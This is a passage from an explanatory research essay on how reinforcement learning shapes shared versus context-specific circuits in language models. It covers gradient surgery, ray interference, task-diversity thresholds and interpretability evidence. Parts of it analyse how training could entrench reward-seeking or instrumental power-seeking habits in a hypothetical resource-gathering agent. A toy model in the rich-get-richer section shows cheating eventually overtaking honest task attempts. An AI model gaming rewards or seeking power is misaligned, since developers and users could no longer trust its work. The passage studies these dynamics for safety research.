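$$g_A' = g_A - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\lVert g_B \rVert^2}\, g_B$$

It does the same for $g_B$ and leaves gradients that agree alone.

Suppose the trading game's rewards are ten times larger, so its direction is (20, 10, 0), while the cloud job's is still (−2, 0, 1). The plain sum is (18, 10, 1), which raises the cloud loss by 35 times the learning rate. After surgery the sum is (3.6, 10.8, 9), which lowers the cloud loss by 1.8 times the learning rate. The shared weight moves a fifth as far as it does under the plain sum, and most of the change is in the local weights. Surgery therefore favours local circuits where contexts conflict, without discouraging sharing where they agree.

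Yu and colleagues tested this on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as reaching for a point or pressing a button. With surgery, one network learned all ten tasks in the smaller test and about 70% of the fifty in the larger one. Without surgery, one network learned fewer than half of the tasks in either test. Separate networks for each task eventually did as well as the network with surgery, but they needed about 2 million more samples on the ten tasks and 15 million more on the fifty.

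A rival method, which pushed the cosines between task gradients towards zero, did much worse than surgery. This suggests that the robot tasks had useful agreement to preserve as well as conflict to remove. It is less clear why surgery works. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) objects that surgery has no clear objective at each step and that its convergence proof covers only two tasks. In practice, surgery also depends on handling the tasks in random order, which suggests that the "conflicting" part of a gradient is not always harmful.

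### Conflict in language models

Recent studies of language models mostly use *GRPO* (group relative policy optimisation), a form of policy gradient. The model answers each question several times, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Conflicts between updates are easy to find when tasks reward different styles of answer. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, trained models with 7 and 8 billion weights on mathematics and open-ended chat. They rewarded correct answers in mathematics and used a second model to score the chat replies. When a Llama model trained on both tasks at once, the two gradients often conflicted. A Qwen model trained on a mixture with even 90% mathematics scored worse on mathematics than one trained on mathematics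 alone.

Cai and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on one task after the other. Training on mathematics first left the model 9.6 points worse at chat than a model trained only on chat. Training on chat first left it only 1.3 points worse at mathematics. The transfer formula can't explain this asymmetry, because $g_A \cdot g_B$ is the same in both directions. Cai and colleagues' explanation is that mathematics training makes the model's answers more uniform, so it then tries fewer kinds of chat reply, while chat training makes its answers more varied. Over a long run, how a context changes what the model explores can matter more than the angle between the gradients.

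Cai and colleagues then applied gradient surgery to each module of the network separately. This raised average scores over plain mixing by 4.3 points for Llama and 4.5 for Qwen, and it worked better than surgery on the whole gradient. Tasks can evidently agree in one part of a network and conflict in another, as the middle position predicts. But the study does not show that the agreement lies in concepts and the conflict in triggers.

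Among tasks with checkable answers, updates from some domains agree and others conflict. Yang and colleagues compared gradients from six domains. Gradients from questions about tables agreed with those from logic, science and "simulation", which includes predicting what a program will output. Gradients from mathematics and coding agreed weakly with those from every other domain, often had negative cosines, and agreed least with each other. Yang and colleagues suspect that the models had already seen so much mathematics and code that only idiosyncratic adjustments remained. Test scores followed a similar pattern. Training on tables alone raised simulation accuracy by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 for training on mathematics alone. *Harmony in Diversity* (2026) also reports both helpful and harmful influences between domains.

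The cosines are an imperfect guide, though. When Yang and colleagues shifted training towards the domains with better-aligned gradients, mathematics and coding scores mostly improved, even though the model trained on those subjects less. *GUPO* (2026) also found negative cosines even between individual questions in the same training batch, and batches with more conflict gave less effective updates. A negative cosine between two domains is therefore weak evidence that they need different circuits, unless conflict is more common between the domains than within them.

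### Updates at right angles

Some studies find almost no overlap between updates, which seems to support separate circuits. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics, science, logic or coding, and compared the total weight change from each run. The cosine similarities between these changes averaged around 0.00001. They were about 0.1 or larger when the model was trained to imitate example answers instead.

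They also trained a separate copy of the model on each of four tasks, added the weight changes together, and then left out one at a time. Leaving out the science change lowered the science score by 10.5 points and barely affected the others. On average, leaving out a task's change lowered that task's score by 7.1 points and raised the others by 0.6, which is what separate local circuits would produce.

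However, the near-zero cosines don't rule out a shared component. Two random directions in a space of 1.5 billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.00003, and training on sampled answers adds a lot of random movement. A small shared component could be important for behaviour and still be undetectable in the total weight change. There is some evidence of one in the same study, where training on mathematics alone raised science accuracy by 7.6 points, more than half of the 13.6 points gained by training on science. This transfer could come from a general reasoning skill or just from learning to give answers in the required form.

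Zhu and colleagues explain the small overlap partly by the way GRPO calculates advantages. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so GRPO doesn't reinforce anything common to all the answers. If the agent gathers first in all eight attempts at a task, for instance, GRPO doesn't strengthen gathering, however well the attempts go. The explanation is incomplete, because the theorem limits the size of the gradients' dot product rather than the angle between them, and two short gradients can still point the same way. But it does qualify Turner's premise that training reinforces power-seeking "over and over", since GRPO reinforces it only while the agent still sometimes does something else.

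*ACLArena* (2026) found a similar lack of overlap in a model trained on four domains in sequence, including mathematics, search and e-commerce. The cosines between the changes added by each stage were all within 0.004 of zero. An initial comparison had given larger values, such as 0.57 between search and the domains that came after it, but it counted the same changes twice because each later model contained all the earlier training.

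Whether training in one domain helps another also depends on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), after a Qwen model and a Gemma model were trained on the same mathematics data, their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. Whether updates from two tasks agree therefore depends on the features and tendencies the model already has before reinforcement training begins.

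### How early success crowds out other contexts

An agent trained on reward learns only from the actions it tries, so it gets little useful experience where it rarely succeeds. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) showed that this can turn a modest conflict between updates into a long delay in learning.

Their smallest example has two contexts, each with a different right action, and three weights, one shared and two local. The cosine between the contexts is always −0.5. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the success rates in the two contexts, and for each context let $v = J(1-J)$, which is largest when the agent succeeds half the time. The policy gradient then changes the first success rate at the speed

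$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = 2v_1^2 - v_1 v_2$$

and the second by the same formula with the numbers swapped. The first term is what the context gains from its own training, and the second is what it loses to the other's.

Suppose the agent succeeds 50% of the time in the first context and 10% in the second. With reward training, the first success rate rises at a speed of 0.10 while the second falls at 0.006. With supervised training on the right actions, both would rise, at speeds of 0.025 and 0.117, so the agent would improve faster in the weaker context. Reward training favors the stronger context because it reinforces the right action only when the agent picks it, which happens less often in the weaker one.

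Once the agent masters the first context, the interference stops, but the agent starts learning the second from an even lower success rate. Total performance barely changes for a long time, which Schaul and colleagues call a *plateau*. With eight contexts, most runs had several plateaus, each exponentially longer than the last. The problem disappeared when each context had its own network or when the agent learned from randomly chosen actions.

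The resource-gathering agent could get stuck in the same way. Suppose it trains in the trading game until its score for gathering is 4. With the activities used above, the shared weight supplies 3.2 of this, which carries over when the agent starts the cloud job. Gathering loses reward there, so the agent should act at once, but it does so only 4% of the time. The average push towards the right action is almost seven times weaker than it would be at 50%. With GRPO and eight attempts per task, 73% of the groups would contain no success, and the agent would learn nothing from them.

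Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, observed the modern form of this problem in a model trained on three types of puzzle. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, and the group gives no gradient if all its answers earn the same reward. This happened much more often for ARC puzzles than for Zebra puzzles. Ordinary GRPO did best on the easiest type, while the harder ones lagged. They gave more weight to the weaker types and replaced questions that gave no gradient, which raised accuracy on the worst type by 16 to 28 points. Groups in which every answer succeeds also give no gradient, so a context that the agent has mastered eventually stops producing updates that could conflict with those from other contexts.

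Ray interference favours a shared habit, with exceptions learned later. The contexts the agent masters first set the shared weights, and the agent then has to learn corrections for conflicting contexts, if it explores enough to learn them at all. If training ends before it learns them, the agent keeps a habit more general than its rewards justified. When contexts agree, early success in some helps the agent learn the others, because the habit transfers.

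### Contexts with larger rewards

A policy-gradient update is proportional to the advantage, so contexts with larger rewards have more influence on the shared weights. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) points out that capping each reward doesn't fully solve this, because the total reward in an episode can still differ greatly between tasks. GRPO removes differences in the unit of reward by dividing by the group's standard deviation, so doubling every reward in the trading game leaves the advantages unchanged.

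Even so, large differences in gradient size remain between tasks. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, trained models with GRPO on equal shares of several tasks. In one Qwen model, the squared length of the coding gradient was up to 15 times that of the mathematics gradient, yet coding was among the tasks that improved least. In a second experiment, the squared gradient length for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that for harder mathematics (nearly six times the length), and arithmetic still had the largest gradients after it had almost stopped improving. Neither rewards, advantages nor text length explained the differences between tasks. Sampling tasks in proportion to gradient length also lowered average accuracy in five of six comparisons, so a large gradient is a poor sign that the model has much to learn from a task.

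The size of the gradients doesn't by itself favour any of the three designs, but it affects which contexts shape the shared weight. In the example with nine ordinary contexts and one exception, the first push on that weight was +16. If the exceptional context had gradients ten times as large as the others, the push would be −2, and the general habit would start to weaken even though nine of the ten contexts rewarded it. In that simple squared-error model, the weights would still reach the values in the table if training continued until every score was right. A real agent might not get that far, because it could stop trying to gather before rewards in the other nine contexts had established the habit.

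## How varied the rewarded situations must be

In the race between pathways, the shared pathway's lead grew with the number of contexts that rewarded the same behaviour. A general habit should therefore require some minimum variety of training contexts. One toy model calculates that minimum from assumed amounts of transfer between contexts. Researchers have also measured experimentally how many tasks or game levels a network must train on before it stops memorising them.

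### A model of general and local methods

The calculation comes from *Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay about when reinforcement learning produces a *reward-seeker*, a model that habitually reasons about how to get a high reward and then acts on that reasoning. A model can also earn high reward without thinking about reward, in the extreme case by memorising a table of good actions for every context.

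The author adds that much of the discussion would apply to any pattern of reasoning that helps in enough of the training, such as instrumental power-seeking. For the resource-gathering agent, the general pattern might be "work out which resources would help and get them first", while a local method might be "in this trading game, hold cash until round ten".

On each attempt in context $i$, the agent uses the general pattern with probability $p_i$ and a local method otherwise. Its average reward is $x_i$ with the general pattern and $y_i$ without it, so its expected reward is

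$$R_i = p_i x_i + (1-p_i)\, y_i$$

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, and training can change each of them. Let $z_i$, $u_i$ and $v_i$ be the log-odds of $p_i$, $x_i$ and $y_i$. If training follows the gradient of expected reward, and lessons from different contexts add up, then

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = k_p \sum_j c^{p}_{ij}\; p_j(1-p_j)(x_j - y_j)$$

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = k_x \sum_j c^{x}_{ij}\; p_j\, x_j(1-x_j), \qquad \frac{dv_i}{dt} = k_y \sum_j c^{y}_{ij}\; (1-p_j)\, y_j(1-y_j)$$

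In the first equation, the general pattern becomes more common wherever it earns more than the local method. The difference $x_j - y_j$ is the *skill gap*. In the other two equations, the agent gets better at whichever method it practises, so a pattern it rarely tries improves slowly. The constants $k$, called *learnabilities*, set how fast each quantity can change. The numbers $c_{ij}$, called *transfers*, set how much a lesson in context $j$ changes the agent in context $i$, and they equal 1 when the two contexts are the same.

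In a single context, a rare general pattern can become dominant if it starts with a higher reward than the local method, and the local method doesn't improve enough to match it in time. It can also become dominant without that initial advantage if the agent improves at it much faster than at the local method.

With $N$ identical contexts and the same transfer $c$ between any two of them, the equations reduce to those for one context, except that each learnability $k$ becomes

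$$k\,[1 + (N-1)\,c]$$

Adding contexts therefore speeds up the learning of patterns that transfer between contexts and has no effect on other patterns. The essay defines the *critical diversity* as the smallest number of contexts $N$ at which the general pattern dominates after training.

A simplified case shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose the general pattern already works perfectly ($x = 1$) but the agent uses it in only 1% of attempts, while the local methods start with a reward of 0.2. Suppose also that the tendency to use the general pattern transfers fully, that local methods don't transfer at all, and that the learnabilities are equal. Dividing the equation for $p$ by the one for $y$ removes time:

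$$\frac{dp}{p^2(1-p)} = N\,\frac{dy}{y^2(1-y)}$$

Integrating both sides gives the frequency of the general pattern at the point where the local methods have become nearly perfect.

| Contexts trained | How often the agent uses the general pattern once local methods earn 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 11 | 99.8% |

The critical diversity here is 11. It rises to 101 if the pattern starts at 0.1% of attempts, and to 1,004 at 0.01%. A pattern that is ten times rarer needs about ten times as many contexts, because the agent has to produce it by chance before reward can strengthen it. The calculations in *Physics of RL*, where the general skill also has to be learned, likewise give a roughly straight line when critical diversity is plotted against the pattern's starting frequency on logarithmic scales.

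The author also simulated up to 10,000 contexts that differ from one another, representing them as points in a space where transfer falls with distance. The general pattern again became more common as the number of contexts grew, provided it had a skill advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the local methods.

### What the model assumes about transfer

The three designs differ only in that last condition. The transfers depend on how closely the gradients from different contexts align, and the author sets them by hand. The tendency to use the general pattern has a transfer near 1 with one shared feature and 0 with separate local circuits. With a shared concept and local triggers, the *skill* may transfer almost perfectly while the tendency to use it doesn't. In the simplified case above, the agent would then have to learn the tendency separately in each context, and its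 use of the pattern would rise from 1% of the time to 1.1%, even though it could carry out the pattern perfectly from the start.

If the tendency transfers only partially, at 0.1 instead of 1, the critical diversity rises from 11 contexts to 94, which a large training run can still easily include. But if local methods also transfer a little, at 0.02, the general pattern can never become more than five times as learnable as they are, however many contexts the developer adds, and it never passes 2%. So the claim that more variety favours general patterns depends on the ratio of the two transfer rates, and a local method that is useful in a few neighbouring contexts can be enough to block the general pattern.

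One commenter on the essay thought it did a good job of formalising why varied training might favour general patterns, "if updates to it actually transfer across environments". The commenter also thought it quite plausible that drives specific to a context would make the best strategies there easier to find and learn.

The author acknowledges the model's other simplifications. It sorts every attempt into one of two kinds, treats reward-seeking as a single number and adds up transfers linearly. It also assumes that practice at a local method never helps the general pattern. That last assumption is probably the least realistic, since an agent that knows how a trading game works will also be better at planning which resources to get in it. If local practice helped the general pattern but not the reverse, the general pattern would win more easily.

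A different commenter wanted the model to include a penalty for each skill. The commenter argued that a general skill should replace local ones however rare it is at first, because a thousand local skills would incur a larger penalty for the same reward. But training should not produce a general pattern that works only by drawing on local skill in each context, because that pattern would add to the penalty without adding much reward. The model has no term for either effect. The commenter also pointed out that generality can't be what separates reward-seeking from local skill, because arithmetic presumably generalises very well too and nobody would call it reward-seeking. Turner's argument faces the same difficulty here as with people's arms, because the equations describe how a pattern spreads, whether it is a value or only a skill.

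To test the model, the author proposes small experiments in which researchers set the skill gap themselves. They would first train a language model to use reward-seeking reasoning fairly often, then apply reinforcement learning in one context at a time and measure transfer to the other contexts directly. Training on larger sets of contexts would then show whether a lower starting frequency of this reasoning is enough.

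### Game levels and readable features

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton and colleagues varied the number of contexts in reinforcement learning itself. They trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character jumps over hazards to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program generates the levels at random, so the researchers could choose how many different ones an agent saw, and they trained two agents for each number of levels. Two of the researchers then judged how many features in a middle layer were interpretable, meaning that a feature kept picking out the same kind of object and affected the agent's forecast of success in a sensible way. The table gives averages.

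| Levels in training | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All of these agents completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on, so their training scores did not reveal the difference. An agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level took, and its features responded to irrelevant objects in the background. An agent trained on tens of thousands of levels had features for coins, enemies and obstacles that worked in levels it had never seen.

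To explain this, Hilton and colleagues proposed the *diversity hypothesis*, which predicts that a network will usually form readable features for an aspect of the game, such as its objects or colours, when training varies that aspect enough, and not otherwise. CoinRun varies the layout of objects but has only a few visual patterns. The researchers found readable features for objects, but the earlier layers had mostly memorised colour combinations. If the hypothesis is right, the *kind* of variety matters as much as the amount. Ten thousand trading games with different prices would give the resource-gathering agent good features for prices but would not push it to form one that covers both cash and ore.

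The evidence for the hypothesis is thin, and its proposers call it "highly unproven". The judges could partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend looked clear. Even the agent with the most varied training didn't rely on one feature per object, since it evidently had other ways to detect buzzsaws, one of the hazards. It failed 0.37% of levels because of buzzsaws normally, 12.8% after the researchers edited its weights to remove the buzzsaw feature, and 32.2% when they made the buzzsaws invisible.

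### When networks stop memorising tasks

Experiments outside reinforcement learning give more precise thresholds, because the researchers know exactly what the memorised solution and the general one would predict. Most of these experiments concern *in-context learning*, in which a network works out a task from examples in its input without changing its weights.

Work on this question follows the pattern set by *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023). Each task in the paper is a hidden list of eight numbers used to turn inputs into noisy outputs, and the network sees up to 16 examples. The network can either memorise its training tasks and average the ones that fit the examples, or use *ridge regression*, a standard formula that estimates the eight numbers for any task. The first method is the best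 possible on the training tasks but does badly on new ones.

The network switched from memorising to a general method between 16,384 and 32,768 training tasks. More examples per task pushed it further toward memorising below the threshold and toward ridge regression above it, where memorising would still have given a lower training loss. A smaller network switched between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Enlarging this network raised the threshold, while weight decay lowered it, which fits the earlier argument that weight decay penalises copies. The threshold only about doubled each time the researchers doubled the length of the hidden list, even though the number of possible tasks grows exponentially with that length. This is fairly encouraging for the idea of a general habit, because training can produce a general method without covering the space of tasks.

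Other kinds of task diversity matter besides the number of tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used a different notion of task diversity and found a similar transition from a specialised solution to a general one. They also mapped how this kind of diversity interacts with the number of tasks.

The cost that the commenter wanted appears in Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They treat training as a gradual weighing of the two solutions. After $t$ steps on $D$ tasks, the log-odds that the network memorises are

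$$\gamma\, t^{\,1-a}\, \Delta L(D) \;-\; \Delta K(D)$$

$\Delta L$ is how much better the memorising solution predicts the training data than the generalising one, and $\Delta K$ is how much more complex it is. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each solution needs. The constants $\gamma$ and $a$ set how fast evidence builds up. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. Later, the evidence can outweigh complexity, and the network switches to memorising. With three fitted constants, the formula predicted networks' outputs very closely in three kinds of task.

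Two of their results are evidence against a lasting general habit. Wider networks behaved as if complexity were penalised less, so they memorised more. Even with many tasks, networks drifted slowly towards memorising, which contradicts the claim by Raventós and colleagues that above the threshold, networks only get closer to the general method. The time this drift takes grows faster than the number of tasks, so in practice training may well end before the drift is complete.

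The formula also implies a condition that the experiments don't test. If a local rule earns no more reward than the general habit in any context, $\Delta L$ is zero and the simpler solution remains favoured however long training lasts. An agent for which "gather first" is right everywhere should therefore keep the general habit, while one that can earn extra reward from details of each context that the habit misses may replace it with memorised local rules.

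### A threshold set by a race

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examined the circuits inside a network on both sides of the switch between memorising and generalising. Their tasks are *Markov chains*, random sequences in which the chance of each next symbol depends only on the current one. The general circuit finds earlier appearances of the current symbol in the sequence and counts what followed them. The memorising circuit identifies which training chain produced the sequence and retrieves that chain's probabilities.

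They found evidence of two thresholds. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorised them and never formed the accurate general circuit. Between 94 and roughly 7,000, it generalised first and memorised later if training went on long enough. Above 7,000, they estimate that it can't store the chains reliably and so keeps the general circuit indefinitely.

A race between the two circuits sets the lower threshold. The network learns to rely on whichever circuit currently predicts better, which weakens the gradient to the other. To test this explanation, Gibson and colleagues slowed the general circuit's learning without changing what the network could represent, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they gave the memorising circuit an input identifying the current chain, the threshold rose tenfold. This second result matters for triggers because an agent that gets an explicit label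 for each context, such as an instruction naming the job, may need far more contexts to form a general habit than one that has to infer the context.

Even when the network memorises, it uses mostly the same circuits for every task. It compresses the sequence into a short code for the chain, and a common set of weights turns that code into predictions. When the researchers replaced the code with one from another chain, the network predicted according to the other chain. So the network behaves as if it had one copy per task, although only the code differs. This is closer to a shared concept with local triggers, so failure on new tasks is weak evidence for separate circuits.

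The thresholds in these experiments range from about a hundred tasks to tens of thousands, and the routing network needed 40% of all pairings rather than a fixed number. None of these thresholds can be carried over to a language model that learns from reward. The experiments also used families of tasks for which a single general method is right, which makes generalising easier than it would be for a habit with many exceptions.

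### Why early habits can decide the outcome

Near the lower threshold, chance determined which circuit became dominant. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 chains each, varying only the random seed. Some formed the general circuit early, while others still hadn't formed it after 50,000 steps.

A toy model from the research group Geodesic shows how reinforcement learning can produce the same kind of split. The agent chooses among a few strategies, each with an adjustable score $\theta_i$ that sets its probability $p_i$. The policy gradient changes the scores at the speed

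$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $r_i$ is the strategy's reward and $\bar r$ the current average. If two strategies earn the same reward, their advantages are equal, but the agent uses one more often and so reinforces it more often. The ratio of their probabilities then keeps growing in favour of whichever started ahead. Geodesic calls this a *rich-get-richer* effect and gives a proof.

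The effect is large. Suppose the resource-gathering agent initially uses a general habit in 20% of its attempts and a local rule in 10%. Both earn a reward of 1, and the other 70% of attempts fail. Once failures fall to 1%, the agent uses the general habit 92% of the time and the local rule 7%. Swapping the two starting frequencies would reverse the result. With equal starting frequencies the equation predicts a tie, but real training works from small samples. In Geodesic's simulations, whichever strategy came up more by chance in the first few batches tended to take over, especially with small batches and large steps.

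A head start can even outweigh a higher reward for a while. In another of the group's examples, honest attempts at a task succeed 80% of the time and cheating always succeeds. If the agent starts with 20% honest attempts and 5% cheating, the score for honesty at first rises three times as fast. But once nearly all attempts are honest, the average reward is close to 0.8, so honesty earns almost no more than average while cheating earns about 0.2 more. With enough further training, cheating overtakes honesty, so an early lead is permanent only between strategies that earn the same reward.

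A shared habit and a set of local rules can both earn full reward in every trained context, so reward may not distinguish between them. Geodesic modeled this kind of case with two motives that lead to identical actions in training and opposite actions elsewhere. The starting mix of motives determined which one came to dominate, even though the success rate during training looked the same in every run. The group says its models don't prove that the same happens in language models. But it cites an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), who deliberately built models with mixed motives and found similar dynamics under reinforcement learning.

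Geodesic's model has only one task, so it can't show how variety changes the contest. The extension is short, however. Suppose the general habit has one score that $N$ contexts share, while each context's local rule has its own. The shared score collects $N$ pushes for each one that a local score gets, so

$$\frac{d\theta_{\text{general}}}{d\theta_{\text{local}}} = N\,\frac{p_{\text{general}}}{p_{\text{local}}}$$

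Solving this shows that the general habit eventually dominates if $N$ is larger than the starting ratio $p_{\text{local}}/p_{\text{general}}$, and the local rules dominate if $N$ is smaller. If an agent starts by using a local rule in 20% of its attempts and the general habit in 1%, it needs more than 20 contexts for the general habit to dominate. If both start at 5%, two contexts are enough.

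## What language models reuse and what they duplicate

The thresholds in the previous section come from small networks and artificial tasks. Large language models allow a more direct test because they do the same job in many kinds of text. A model adds numbers in invoices, code and word problems, and it uses the meaning of "small" in every language it handles. Researchers can look inside the model and check whether it uses the same parts each time. It often does for the middle steps of a computation, but it also has separate parts for particular kinds of input and output, and it sometimes stores the same fact twice. Almost all of this evidence concerns abilities such as adding and recalling, so it bears more on the agent's concept of a resource than on its habit of gathering.

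### How researchers measure reuse

Researchers first find the parts of the model that produce a behaviour. They write two prompts that differ slightly but have different correct continuations, such as "The keys on the cabinet", which continues with "are", and "The key on the cabinet", which continues with "is". They run the model on both prompts, then run the first again with the activity of a single part copied in from the second. If this makes "is" more likely, that part helps to choose the verb. This method is called *activation patching*. Testing millions of neurons one at a time is slow, so many studies use *attribution patching*, which estimates all the effects at once from gradients. The parts with the largest effects make up the circuit for the task.

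Researchers then find the circuit for another task and compare the two. They usually measure overlap as the number of parts the circuits share divided by the number of distinct parts across both. If two circuits of 100 parts each share 60, they have 140 distinct parts between them, so their overlap is 60/140, or about 0.43.

Overlap doesn't show that the common parts do the same thing in both tasks. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, therefore also test whether the circuit for task B can do task A. They run the model on a prompt from task A, but only the connections in B's circuit carry activity from that prompt. All the others carry activity from the altered prompt, which has a different right answer. The score is

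$$F(A,B) = \frac{m_{B} - m_{\text{altered}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{altered}}}$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the right answer on the original prompt, on the altered prompt, and with only B's circuit seeing the original. If these preferences are 4, −4 and 2, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. A third kind of test copies activity recorded in one task or format into another and checks whether the answer changes as expected.

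The three designs predict different amounts of circuit overlap. If the resource-gathering agent has one shared feature, its circuits for gathering in the trading game and the cloud job should overlap heavily, and each should work in place of the other. If it has separate local circuits, the overlap should be near chance. If it has a shared concept with local triggers, overlap should be high in the parts that detect resources and low in the parts that determine whether the agent acts on them.

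### Two tasks with most of their attention heads in common

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks that look quite different in GPT2-Medium, a small model by today's standards. In the first, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and has to supply "Matthew". In the second, it reads a list of three coloured objects and has to give the colour of one of them. The researchers studied the model's *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one word to another.

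In the name task, some heads detect that "Robert" appears twice. They activate *inhibition heads*, which steer *mover heads* away from the repeated name. The mover heads then copy the remaining name into the answer. In the colour task, the model again detects a repeated word (the object in the question also appears in the list), and mostly the same mover heads copy a colour. In the middle stage, however, the inhibition heads don't contribute, and other heads determine where the mover heads attend.

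Of the 32 heads that mattered most in at least one task, 25 mattered in both, an overlap of 78%. GPT2-Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of this size would share about two. A circuit that other researchers had found for judging which number is greater had essentially nothing in common with the one for names, so not every pair of tasks overlaps this much.

The model always got the name task right but got the colour task right only 49.6% of the time. It always named one of the three colours in the list, so its mistakes came from choosing the wrong one. Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition heads were active in this task too, but spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one. When the researchers forced these three heads and one other to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. The mover heads also attended less to the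 wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for names.

The higher score shows that the link from inhibition heads to mover heads works in the colour task, even though the model doesn't normally make good use of it there. The circuit is shared, but its input in the colour task is faulty. The score doesn't mean that the model had a hidden ability to do the task, because the researchers had to know the right answer to make this change.

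In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) tested a similar transfer from meaningless symbols to ordinary language. They found attention heads that made a model's choice between two answers depend on how often each of two letters appeared. They then gave the model sixteen short reports, such as "the item is open", and asked which of two states had more support. Switching off eight heads chosen using only the symbol task lowered accuracy on the reports by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 for random heads in the same layers.

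The order of the symbols mattered more than the wording around them. When Li and colleagues reworded the prompt, the chosen heads kept most of their influence. But when the researchers chose heads using one symbol order and copied those heads' activity between prompts with a different order, the results ranged from almost full recovery of the effect to a worse match than copying nothing. Prompts that look alike to a person can therefore rely on different heads.

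### Shared meanings and separate languages

Different languages are a good test of sharing because they can express the same idea in words that look nothing alike. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a relative of the *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that splits a network's activity into many features that people can try to interpret, with only a few active at once. Their version had 30 million features.

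Researchers asked a language model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, one group of features represented smallness and another represented the request for an opposite. Together, they activated features for largeness. A separate group tracked the language and selected the word to output. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in each language's simplified circuit.

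The swap experiments are more convincing than the counts. In prompts asking for the opposite of "small", Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever of the three languages the prompt used. Replacing the "small" features with "hot" features made it give the opposite of "hot" in each language, and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. However, the synonym features had to be about four times as active as in their original prompt before the answer changed. The swaps therefore show that the same path exists in all three languages, but they are weaker evidence of how much the model relies on it at normal strength.

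This is close to a shared concept with local triggers, and English is the default. The features for largeness promote the English word more strongly than its equivalents in other languages, and the model relies more on language-specific features to produce those equivalents. That resembles the earlier wiring with a common readout and a correction for each context.

Lindsey and colleagues then measured how often the same features were active in a paragraph and its translation. The overlap was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again near the end. The first layers have to turn words into meanings and the last have to turn meanings back into words, and both jobs differ between Chinese and French. Sharing therefore depends heavily on the layer, and an average over all layers would hide this.

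Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples from their successes. They got a satisfying account of the model's behaviour for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their tool also replaces the model's neurons with an imperfect substitute, so it matters that they made the swaps in the original model.

### Addition in unexpected places

One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found it in sums such as 36 + 59, then in text with no visible arithmetic. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when a measurement would end, and in a column of costs that rose by a fixed amount.

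The feature for adding 9 and 6 was also active in a list of academic references. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995. The year before the first volume was 1959, so the model could work out the last digit of volume 36's date by adding 9 and 6. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The feature was useful in many kinds of text, and it evidently worked in this obscure one too, once other parts of the model had detected that addition was needed and supplied the numbers.

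The model can also use the same features for different purposes. In the expression (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push by default towards the answer "9". Other features detect that the calculation isn't finished, and the model uses the 9 as a step towards 27. This bears on the earlier question of whether triggers are on or off by default, because the shared features drive the output unless the context redirects them. In an unfamiliar context that lacks the right cues, the model might answer "9" too early.

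### Many narrow rules, used in many formats

Arithmetic also provides evidence of a very fragmented solution. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined the neurons that language models use for simple arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the neurons in that layer, were enough to produce the right answers. Most follow a narrow rule. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others respond to even numbers or to a particular pattern of digits. Many of these neurons each raise the right number's score slightly, and no single one determines the answer.

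Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". These heuristics are rules for producing a number, not tendencies to act. They could classify 91% of the important neurons by such rules. Accuracy on the sums a rule covers started at 95%, and removing all the neurons for that rule lowered it by 29 points on average. The other rules made up for much of the loss, as the remaining cheese channels might in the maze agent. About 45% of the neurons that mattered for each operation, such as addition, didn't matter for the other three.

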